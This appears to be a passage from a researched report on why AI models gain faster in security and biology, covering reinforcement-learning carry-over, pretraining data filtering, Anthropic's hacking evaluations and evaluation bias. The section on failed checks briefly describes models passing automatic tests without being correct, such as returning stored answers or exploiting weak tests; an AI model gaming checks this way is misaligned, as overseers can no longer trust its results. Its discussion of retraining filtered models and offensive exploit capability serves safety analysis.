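Training in one field helped more with easy tests in other fields than with hard ones. For example, it improved results on simple programming exercises far more than on competition programming. Training in one field could also lower scores in another. Training on a harder selection of mathematics problems raised the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the score on a simple programming test from 82.3% to 73.1%.

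By this pattern, practice on programming should help with security in general but help least with the hardest security tasks. This is consistent with the doubt about whether carry-over can explain April's jump in exploit development. However, it extrapolates a long way from the evidence, which comes from models of 7 and 32 billion parameters that were never tested on security.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the check itself makes the difference, a question that matters more for Wei's argument. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics with an automatic check, and another on open-ended chat requests with rewards from a preference model, a second AI system that predicts which answers people will like without being given the correct answer.

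| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Open-ended chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with an automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 64.2% |
| Chat with a preference model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 79.4% |

Mathematics practice raised the model's programming score by 24 points, which is good evidence of carry-over, but it didn't raise the science score. Chat practice, which didn't involve checking answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much. On this evidence, large gains in checkable fields don't require automatic checks. Checks seem to matter more on the hardest problems. Across three years of AIME, the model scored 7.7% without training, 11.7% after chat practice and 14.3% after mathematics practice with a check.

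Yin and colleagues suggest that a good preference model may reward sound reasoning even without having the correct answer. Alternatively, the ability may already have been in the model, and almost any sensible training would have brought it out. Most of the gain in mathematics and programming appeared with only 1,000 prompts. That is very little practice for learning a new skill, so it favours the second explanation.

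Some apparent carry-over of skill comes from learning the answer format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models trained to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. On a separate mathematics test, the untrained model scored 13%, largely because it didn't write its answers in the required format. Imitating examples raised the score to 55%, mostly by teaching it the format. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%, and only those last ten points look like mathematical skill that carried over.

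### New ability, or ability that was already there?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or elicits existing ones, making a model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single try, but it has a better than 90% chance of solving it at least once in 128. Training could raise its single-attempt score on that problem to 60% without enabling it to solve anything new.

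*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the original models led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Training had made the models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read a sample of the original models' correct answers and found at least one sound solution to nearly every solved problem.

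Other results suggest that models are even closer to having the skill before training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training. The untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts, though this is less striking given that nearly a quarter of its single attempts were already correct.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 harder problems from AIME, on which training had raised a small model's score from 10% to 19.3%. They had the untrained model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's preferred next token wherever it differed from the untrained model's. Replacing only about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the untrained model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a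 Cue From Training Data* (2026) similarly found that fixing the first two tokens of an answer could bring an untrained model close to its trained counterpart.

Changing a few tokens can still change an answer substantially, though, because each token affects everything that follows. The altered answers were nearly twice as long as the untrained model's. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) had matched the benefits of training by choosing more carefully among answers an untrained model was already likely to give, but when Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried this on the AIME problems, it brought no consistent improvement. On hard problems, the trained model evidently makes decisions that are hard to get from the untrained model, even when it is used better.

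The robot puzzles are the best evidence that training can create an ability. The model went from no solutions in 128 attempts to solving nearly every puzzle of that type, in a language that didn't exist when developers pretrained it. In related tests with simulated bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder versions and combine skills they had practised separately, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that training can create abilities, reporting that practice on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build chains of reasoning it could not produce before.

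Both camps may be right about different problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained very small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what pretraining had contained. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning only made the models more reliable. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, gave them new ability, including on problems with up to 20. Practice on problems that were much too hard did not produce these gains. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning taught the models to reason about an unfamiliar subject only if it had made up about 1% of their pretraining data; 0.1% was not enough.

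This account is the most convincing because the researchers controlled what the models had already seen, although a model with 100 million parameters may not behave like a leading model. It also agrees with the arithmetic of mixed groups. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved but likewise concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to what the model can already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning creates abilities only when combined with search, interaction or new information. Programming offers plenty of interaction, since a model can run its code and read the error messages.

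The distinction between creating a new ability and making an existing one more reliable has limited importance for safety, because a model that succeeds most of the time is a very different tool from one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. When answers are easy to check, people can also run a weaker model many times and keep the answer that passes. A programmer can sort through a hundred candidate programs in minutes, but nobody can do that with a hundred laboratory protocols. Automatic checks therefore widen the gap between software and bench biology both in training and in use.

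### When checks fail, and when skill grows without them

An automatic check rewards any answer that passes, even a wrong one. The date-sorting function could pass by recognising the 20 test lists and returning stored answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the only way verifiable rewards go wrong is that a model finds solutions that satisfy the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak tests. Developers accept this risk because the alternative, scoring answers with a preference model, has its own problems. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers used only prompts with an unambiguous automatic check, so that errors in a preference model couldn't drown out the signal.

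Partial credit made the robot puzzles learnable, but it can also backfire. *COBALT* (2026) reports that when programs earned credit in proportion to the tests they passed, models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. The researchers then gave 1.0 to programs that passed every test and only 0.2 to those that passed at least half but not all.

Even an accurate check may provide too little information. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model learned to answer questions by searching and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. It improved at first, then stalled below the score of a smaller published model. The reward showed whether an answer was right, but not when to search again or how to improve a poor query. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that checking the reasoning steps as well as the answer reduced cheating and improved accuracy, but they used artificial problems that came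 with a complete record of the correct steps, which real tasks seldom have.

Long attacks on computer networks have this difficulty too. A successful takeover is easy to recognise, but it may take hours of work, and the result doesn't show which decisions helped. Security's high score on Wei's criteria therefore applies better to single flaws than to whole operations.

Biology is the bigger problem for the theory. Even written science answers are hard to check. Cheng, Hao and colleagues had to use a small AI model to judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference, so their science rewards weren't strictly verifiable. Because the questions and the judging were noisy, they filtered science more strictly than mathematics. They kept 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, compared with 54,400 of about 162,000 in mathematics, though they made some of the cuts only to limit the collection's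 size.

Yet models overtook biologists with PhDs on AISI's written questions months before the first models that reason at length appeared. Training with verifiable rewards became a main source of progress only with those later models, so it can't explain the earlier gains. It may have helped since, because a written question with a known answer is far easier to check than an experiment. But the models must have learned most of their biology another way, most likely from pretraining text.

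## What the training data contains and what happens when parts are left out

A model can learn from pretraining only what people have written down, and people have written far more about some skills than others. Software is unusually well documented. Public code collections include the history of each program, so a security fix often shows both the flawed version and the corrected one. Bug reports describe how to make a program fail. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of flaws they have found, and players in capture-the-flag contests post their solutions. A model can therefore read about most stages of an attack, in the same medium it would use to carry one out.

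Biology also has a huge open literature, but it covers the work less evenly. A methods section may condense weeks of work into a few paragraphs written for readers who already have the tacit skills of lab work. If data shapes what models can do, models should be strong on biological knowledge but less useful in the lab, which roughly matches the results of the tests with experts and novices.

### How much code and science models read

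Some of the clearest public figures are several years old. The Pile, a training collection that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, was about 17% biomedical papers and abstracts, 8% public code and 6% American court opinions. In 2023, 4.5% of the training data for Meta's first Llama model came from the code-sharing site GitHub. A year later, code made up about 17% of the data for Llama 3. The total also grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, so the amount of code rose roughly fortyfold.

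The leading laboratories don't publish such figures. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026, only as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study from August 2025, some developers reported filtering their data for safety, but none described how they did it, how much they removed or how it affected the model's capabilities.

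Having a lot of training text on a subject can explain why models are good at it, but not why they improve at it faster than at other subjects. The Pile held nearly as much legal text as code, so if quantity alone drove progress, models would have improved about as much in law as in coding. A growing share of code in the training data would better explain the faster improvement, and Meta's figures show that share growing, at least up to 2024.

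Pretraining data may also matter because it makes later training possible. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found in their experiments that reinforcement learning could build on a subject only if that subject had made up at least about 1% of the pretraining data. If anything similar holds for large models, code and biomedicine passed that threshold long ago, but unwritten laboratory skills have not.

None of this shows that the data caused the skill. To show that, someone has to train one model with certain text and another without it, then compare the two.

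### Models that never read about weapons

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They built several classifiers, models that score how harmful a document is, and chose one small enough to run on the whole collection. They then trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other only on documents that scored below a chosen threshold. Both models trained on the same number of documents, so any difference between them came from the content of the documents rather than the amount.

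The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, on which guessing gives 25%. At the chosen setting, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. To see how large a loss this is, we have to subtract what guessing would achieve:

share of knowledge kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

By this measure, the filter removed a third of the model's knowledge. Scores for general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, code and prose did not fall significantly.

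This is good evidence that the two kinds of knowledge can be separated, but the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so filtering had little room to lower its score. The filtered model also kept two-thirds of that margin. Either the classifier missed many relevant documents or the model could answer some questions from ordinary science, and the experiment doesn't show which.

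Deciding what counts as harmful was also harder than expected. The most accurate classifier in preliminary tests was a large model given written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines catching harmful documents with sparing harmless ones. But when Chen and colleagues added it to their filter as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They had tested the classifier on AI-written documents and suspect that real documents were too different.

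Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training could restore the removed knowledge. That matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it further and undo its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed dual-use biology from the pretraining data, then trained the filtered model as an attacker might, on up to 25,000 papers about virology, bioweapons and related topics. The University of Oxford (2025) reports that the model resisted relearning the material through 10,000 training steps and more than 300 million tokens, which made filtering over ten times as effective as the best earlier methods.

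Three hundred million tokens across 25,000 papers is about 12,000 tokens per paper, or roughly one pass through each. That is a serious effort for an amateur, but only about 0.002% of the tokens Meta used to pretrain Llama 3, so a well-funded group could do far more training.

*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, a later study by researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which lets a developer keep most of a useful paper that contains one unwanted passage. The study used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous field. With filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters would need about 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same level in medicine. The model kept its abilities in related fields, and the trade-off between removing medical ability and keeping those other abilities was better than with document filtering.

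### A removable module for security knowledge

Those three studies left out biology, medicine or weapons-related text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an experiment that AE Studio carried out with Anthropic and that also covered security. The method, called GRAM, adds groups of neurons to every layer of the model, one group for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, it can use all its general knowledge to predict the next word, but the training algorithm changes only the virology group. Knowledge of virology should therefore collect in that group, which the developer can later delete.

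The experiment covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Since each of the four subjects can be on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Deleting a subject's group worked about as well as never training on that subject, and general performance did not suffer. This held at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between "on" and "off" was greater in larger models.

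GRAM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. By contrast, the researchers could easily reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, because it had only suppressed the knowledge.

These results suggest that a developer can separate security knowledge from other knowledge. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, and a model that predicts security articles poorly might still be able to find a flaw in a program. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products, and it warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The evidence about hacking itself comes from two much larger models that Anthropic released in 2026.

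### Claude Opus 4.7, where Anthropic tried to hold hacking back

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, about a week after it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's security capabilities. It did not describe the methods or estimate their effect.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, particularly on the hardest tasks, but its hacking scores hardly moved. This suggests that programming and hacking are not a single skill. In the table, the figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, and the rest come from the safety report that Anthropic published with Opus 4.8 in May. The general index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calculated here from only 11 tests.

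| Model | General index | Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | Full Firefox exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | 74% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 73% | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 79% | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 83% | 70.8% |

The second column of scores fits the idea that Anthropic's efforts worked, since Opus 4.7 improved at programming but not at reproducing flaws. The Firefox test fits it less well, because Opus 4.7 improved considerably at the early stages of exploitation. Opus 4.6 got partway to an exploit in 22.8% of its attempts, while Opus 4.7 got at least partway in 45.2% according to thezvi, or 35.2% according to Anthropic's later report.

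General ability might even explain Opus 4.7's low rate of full exploits. The odds of a full exploit rise about 4.4-fold per point on the general index between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and about 3.2-fold per point between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. These factors are similar enough that one very steep curve could roughly fit all three models. Opus 4.7 would then have rarely succeeded because it was slightly less capable overall. The calculation is fragile, since Opus 4.7's 1.2% rate is only three successes in 250 attempts, but it suggests that the low rate is weak evidence for any other cause.

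The results are compatible with either a modest reduction in hacking skill or none at all. To find out which, Anthropic would need to train a second Opus 4.7 in the ordinary way and compare the two.

### Claude Opus 5, which got no security exercises

Opus 5 is a better test because it is close to Anthropic's strongest models in general ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes it as near the level of Fable 5 and as the best available model on some tests of coding and office work. But it trails Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, on security. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8.

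Anthropic ran the following tests with its safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: found a flaw | 38.5% of targets | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: full exploit | 0 targets | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: full exploit | 8.8% of attempts | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

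Anthropic used only nine CyScenarioBench challenges here, so those scores differ from the ones it reported in June.

Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at vulnerability discovery but fell well short of it at exploit development. If general ability determined performance at both, Opus 5 should have come close at both, because it is close to Mythos 5 overall. Anthropic's restraint may therefore have made some difference.

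But the comparison with Opus 4.8 shows how limited that difference was. Anthropic avoided security tasks in training both models, yet the number of full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic says it did not optimise Sonnet 5, a less capable model, for security either, and that any security skill it has probably came from general ability. Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits. These three models are the most direct evidence so far that hacking skill carries over from general training, but they all come from one company, and their results range from no full exploits to nearly the best available.

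### Why does Opus 5 trail Mythos 5?

A smaller model might trail Mythos 5 even with identical training. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes part of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 to the avoided training but suspects that size matters too. Anthropic doesn't disclose either model's size. Opus 5's lower price suggests that it may be smaller, though prices also depend on other factors.

Mythos Preview's results make it harder to attribute Opus 5's weaker exploit writing to the training Anthropic avoided. Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack either. On the open-source test, Mythos Preview wrote full exploits for 12 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5, although it found flaws in slightly fewer targets (76.7% against 79.4%). It was also ahead on Firefox, with 70.8% against 52.4%. If Anthropic treated security exercises the same way for both models, something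 else must explain these gaps.

The two statements may differ in meaning, however. "Not explicitly trained" could still allow some security material in ordinary programming practice, while "intentionally avoided" suggests that Anthropic looked for such exercises and removed them.

Another possible cause is that Opus 5 is worse at long, open-ended work. Biology results can help test this, because Anthropic's statement about avoided training concerns only security. Opus 5 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Mythos 5 scored 56%. But Mythos 5 did better when Anthropic asked each model to plan and run a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. It delivered all 30, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Exploits also take many steps, so the same weakness could keep Opus 5 from completing some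 of them. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only three runs.

AISI's network tests count against this explanation, because a model that couldn't sustain a long task should have done worse on them. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as the Mythos models. In Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine, Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models, but it once reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model had got.

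AISI's results also suggest that the gap in exploit development matters less in practice. AISI judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, poorly secured company networks from the inside. The test networks, like many real ones, contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which an attacker can often use without writing a difficult new exploit.

The gap in exploit development has persisted. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its security tests. Leaving out security exercises probably slows exploit development somewhat, though nobody outside the company can estimate by how much. Even so, Opus 5 was far better at hacking than any model Anthropic had released before April.

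### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

The biology experiments and the two Opus models differ in what was left out of training. Chen, O'Brien and their colleagues removed documents before pretraining. Anthropic's statements about Opus 5 concern training tasks, and it hasn't said that it removed security text from the pretraining data. So the weak results in security could partly reflect a weaker intervention.

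Filtering is still likely to work better in biology, because much of the dangerous knowledge there consists of specific experimental findings. A model that wasn't trained on these findings usually can't derive them from general principles or run the experiments itself. The findings also tend to appear in specialised papers, which a classifier has some chance of recognising.

Security depends more on working methods, most of which programmers also use in ordinary software development. Descriptions of memory errors, for example, appear in textbooks, manuals and bug reports. A developer who removed them all would also remove much of what teaches a model to write reliable software. If the developer left them in, a capable model could work out many methods of attack from what remained.

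Software gives quick feedback, so a hacking model can make up for missing knowledge by trial and error. It may find a kind of flaw it has never read about.

But security and science differ only in degree. The boundary in science isn't clean either, since Chen and colleagues found that when they filtered too aggressively, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. And some security knowledge is factual, such as how a particular browser limits the damage from an attack. Filtering out such facts might make a model slower at exploiting that browser without making it a worse programmer. GRAM's results on security text are compatible with this, and the obvious next step would be to test a model like that on real exploit tasks.

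### How documents can restore what training left out

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but many models can now search the web, and a model trained on enough general biology can follow a specialised paper it has never seen. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt included it, for instance through a search tool, and concludes that developers need other defences as well.

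How much this weakens filtering depends on the user. Filtering does little to hinder an expert who already has the right papers. A novice may not know which papers to look for, and a filtered model without internet access can't name them from memory. Much of the help AI gave the novices studied by Zhang, Knight and colleagues may have been in finding the right sources, but a filtered model with a good search tool could do much of that too. As models do more of their own research, what they learned in pretraining should matter less.

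Open-weight models have the most to gain from filtering despite this limit. A company that runs its own model can screen requests with a safety classifier and block searches or documents, but people who download a model can remove these protections. Filtering is one of the few protections they can't just switch off, because the filtered knowledge was never in the model.

### What defenders and researchers lose

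The same text that could help someone make a weapon can help a scientist develop a vaccine or a hospital prepare for an outbreak. A developer that uses a classifier can lift the restriction for people it has vetted, but it can't do that with knowledge it filtered out of the training data. A biosecurity laboratory that needed advanced virology would need a separate model, and Anthropic considers a second leading model too expensive to train. GRAM attempts to solve this by letting the developer keep the virology group for the laboratory and delete it for everyone else.

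In security, how much defenders lose depends on which skill the model lacks. Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which is mostly what software maintainers need. Anthropic lets all users search source code for flaws with Opus 5, although it blocked this use of Fable 5. Professionals who test their clients' defences lose more, because they often need working exploits. Anthropic will remove the blocks for approved testers, but Opus 5 will still be worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

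## How much of the pattern comes from where evaluators look

Shared skills, automatic checks and training data would each make models really improve faster in some fields than in others. The remaining explanation is that models only seem to improve faster in security and biology because evaluators test those fields more intensively than most others.

Evaluators' uneven attention to different fields could mislead in two ways. Without good scores for neglected fields, nobody can tell whether those fields kept pace. Testers in security may also work harder to get the best out of a model, which would inflate its scores. But if that extra effort adds five points to every model's score, it doesn't change the measured gain. An older model scores 105 instead of 100 and a newer one scores 115 instead of 110, so the gain is ten points either way. Extra effort would exaggerate the gain only if testers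 tried harder with the newer model, or if the newer model benefited more from the same effort.

### Why companies and governments test these fields

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of the twelve companies monitor only two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction (including biological and chemical weapons), harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. Only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four.

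Every member of the Frontier Model Forum lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Most set thresholds for a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and for its ability to complete an attack without human help. A company has to run security tests to know whether a model has reached those thresholds. Its safety framework gives it no reason to test contract drafting, though it may do so for commercial reasons.

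Laws reinforce this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to supply a framework, and California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own. Governments also run their own tests through bodies such as AISI and CAISI. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported that US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for assessing leading models.

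Models could be improving just as fast in a hazardous field that the frameworks don't cover, and routine safety testing would not detect it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies rarely explain why they leave a risk out, and that none commits to a process for finding new kinds of risk. OpenAI and Meta also include measurability among their criteria for covering a risk, which favours fields where tests are easy to build.

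However, close testing doesn't always make a field appear to progress quickly. Evaluators pay close attention to biology, including through the $1.9 million laboratory trial, yet scores on the Virology Capabilities Test hardly changed during 2026.

### How hard testers try

Security testers often give a model many chances. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI allows 16 attempts at each of its simulated networks and counts a success if any attempt works. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a single attempt would pass 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If the same model were equally good at legal work, it would score much lower there if testers gave it one attempt and an ordinary prompt.

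Specialists can raise performance further. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that additional training and human expertise helped the company's AI agents beat every public security benchmark within four weeks.

This effort probably explains more of the level of security scores than of their growth. OpenAI's 16-attempt rule applies to older models too, so most of its effect cancels out when we compare generations. Some of the effect remains, since AISI finds that recent models gain more from extra computation than earlier ones did.

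### Why new benchmarks can make growth look faster

When the best models saturate a security test, someone usually builds a harder one. Axios describes a benchmark that Irregular released in June 2026 and others from the companies Wiz and Vals AI. AI progress may seem to stall in fields that get fewer new tests.

In an example with invented numbers, capability in two fields rises from 150 to 160, and every test has a slope of 0.2. The first field has a new test with a difficulty of 155, and the second has only an old one with a difficulty of 130. Under Epoch AI's scoring formula, the first field's score rises from 27% to 73% and the second's from 98.2% to 99.8%, so only the first field's improvement makes news, even though the two fields improved equally.

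Adjusting for test difficulty, as Epoch AI does, removes much of this bias in fields that have enough tests on which models can still improve. It can't reveal gains that no test was hard enough to measure.

But benchmark builders also test harmless skills. In July, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Epoch AI had added nine benchmarks to its collection in June, covering forecasting and research-level physics as well as security. Epoch AI had also just launched tests of how well AI can rebuild large programs and learn a board game through practice. Mathematics has also had demanding tests and large gains. The bigger gap in testing is in work that is hard to mark automatically.

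### Which results reach the public

A company that finds thousands of security flaws has striking results to publicize. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 severe flaws. By the end of June, Anthropic's count of findings of all kinds had passed 23,000. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) matched only 126 of them to published flaws, one of which attackers had exploited. Part of the difference arises because finders usually give maintainers time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

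James Lewis of the policy institute CEPA attributes some of the alarm about Mythos to a deliberate public relations campaign. He argues that the model mainly makes attacks cheaper, and that the leading cyber powers could probably already carry them out. But unimpressive results can also be good publicity, especially for companies that sell rival security tools. Publicity probably affects which gains people hear about more than it affects scores on a fixed test.

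### Did Mythos Preview find more, or did people search more?

The sceptics' case is strongest for vulnerability discovery. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) tracks severe flaws published by 21 notable organisations (17 large vendors, such as Microsoft and Apple, and four open-source organisations). The number of these flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Bogaart and colleagues put the June figure at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

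At the same time, Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in usage credits to search for flaws, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. In simplified form:

confirmed flaws = money spent × confirmed flaws per dollar

A rise of 262% means 3.62 times as many flaws. That could come from spending 3.62 times as much on equally good models, from a model that finds 3.62 times as many flaws on the old budget, or from a 1.9-fold increase in both spending and productivity. The published totals don't show which happened. Spending and productivity are also linked, because people will spend more on a search once they have a model that is good at it.

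The early surge in severe flaws was smaller across all organisations than at the 21, many of which had both the new model and money to use it. Epoch AI's monthly figures for all organisations imply rises of about 57% in April and 99% in May over the 2025 average.

The totals also depend on human labour. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and maintainers had patched 629. More reviewers would raise the number of published flaws even if the model did not improve. Some of the rise is unrelated to Mythos Preview. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points to organisations clearing backlogs and to open-source projects that are only now getting sustained scrutiny.

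### Curl and the small models

Results from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, are evidence against a large leap in AI's ability to find vulnerabilities. *curl up 2026 summary*, by curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reports that other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. In May, Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug, which left one vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing."

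As Stenberg acknowledges, the comparison isn't quite fair to Mythos Preview, because the earlier tools had a chance to find the easy flaws first. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, roughly 50 of them since late May. Some may be in newer code, but one scan probably missed many that were already there, so the number of flaws people find in curl evidently depends on how long they keep looking.

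In November an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 more vulnerabilities in curl. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only one in nine met curl's recently tightened standard for a security flaw. This may help explain why maintainers remain unimpressed even though Anthropic reports that outside reviewers confirmed 94% of its findings.

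Another challenge came from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI search for flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models the function containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised the flaw. But when AISLE later showed six models the repaired function, three times each, they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Fort also notes that the experiment didn't test whether small models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

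The security company Semgrep repeated the exercise with whole files. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that none of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reliably found either of two showcased flaws in eight attempts each. The models did much better when they saw only the relevant function. However, Semgrep used a simple prompt. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in which Vidoc Security paired Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with a coding agent. The results weakened the claim that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws.

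Much of the difficulty in finding flaws is knowing where to look, and a company can partly make up for that by spending money to run a cheap model on every function in a program. Someone then has to sort through the false alarms. A model that wrongly flags two-thirds of sound functions produces about 6,700 false alarms for every 10,000 sound functions it checks, while one that wrongly flags 1% produces 100. The more accurate model therefore saves human labour even if both recognise the same flaws.

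Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovering flaws comes mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. The claim about better judgement is doubtful. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

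Still, industry spending is unlikely to explain everything. On Anthropic's private test of open-source programs, Mythos Preview found flaws in twice as many programs as Opus 4.8 did. Epoch AI says this test is perhaps the closest thing to a discovery benchmark on which scores can still rise, although it partly measures exploitation. A gap that large on the same programs probably reflects better discovery.

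### Why the exploit results hold up better

Tests of exploit development set in advance which flaws a model works on and how much effort it can spend. On ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two hours per flaw, so companies' spending on finding new flaws can't explain the roughly tenfold gap between the two models.

Extra attempts can still substitute for skill up to a point. The rough estimates given earlier for Firefox were a 0.4% success rate for Opus 4.6 and 36% for Mythos Preview. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would need about 110 independent attempts to match Mythos Preview's chance of success in one. But repetition helps only if the failures are due to chance. On ExploitBench, the older models kept stopping at the same barrier, and more attempts might not have got them past it.

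The jump in exploit development is therefore real, but evaluators may have missed a jump of the same size in a field without comparable tests.

### More recorded flaws, fewer extra attacks

Skill at finding security flaws does not seem to lead directly to harm, because attackers exploit few of the flaws that are found. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026 by November 13, more than twice the total for 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the flaws to Anthropic, though that count may leave out some that Anthropic's partners found. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the total.

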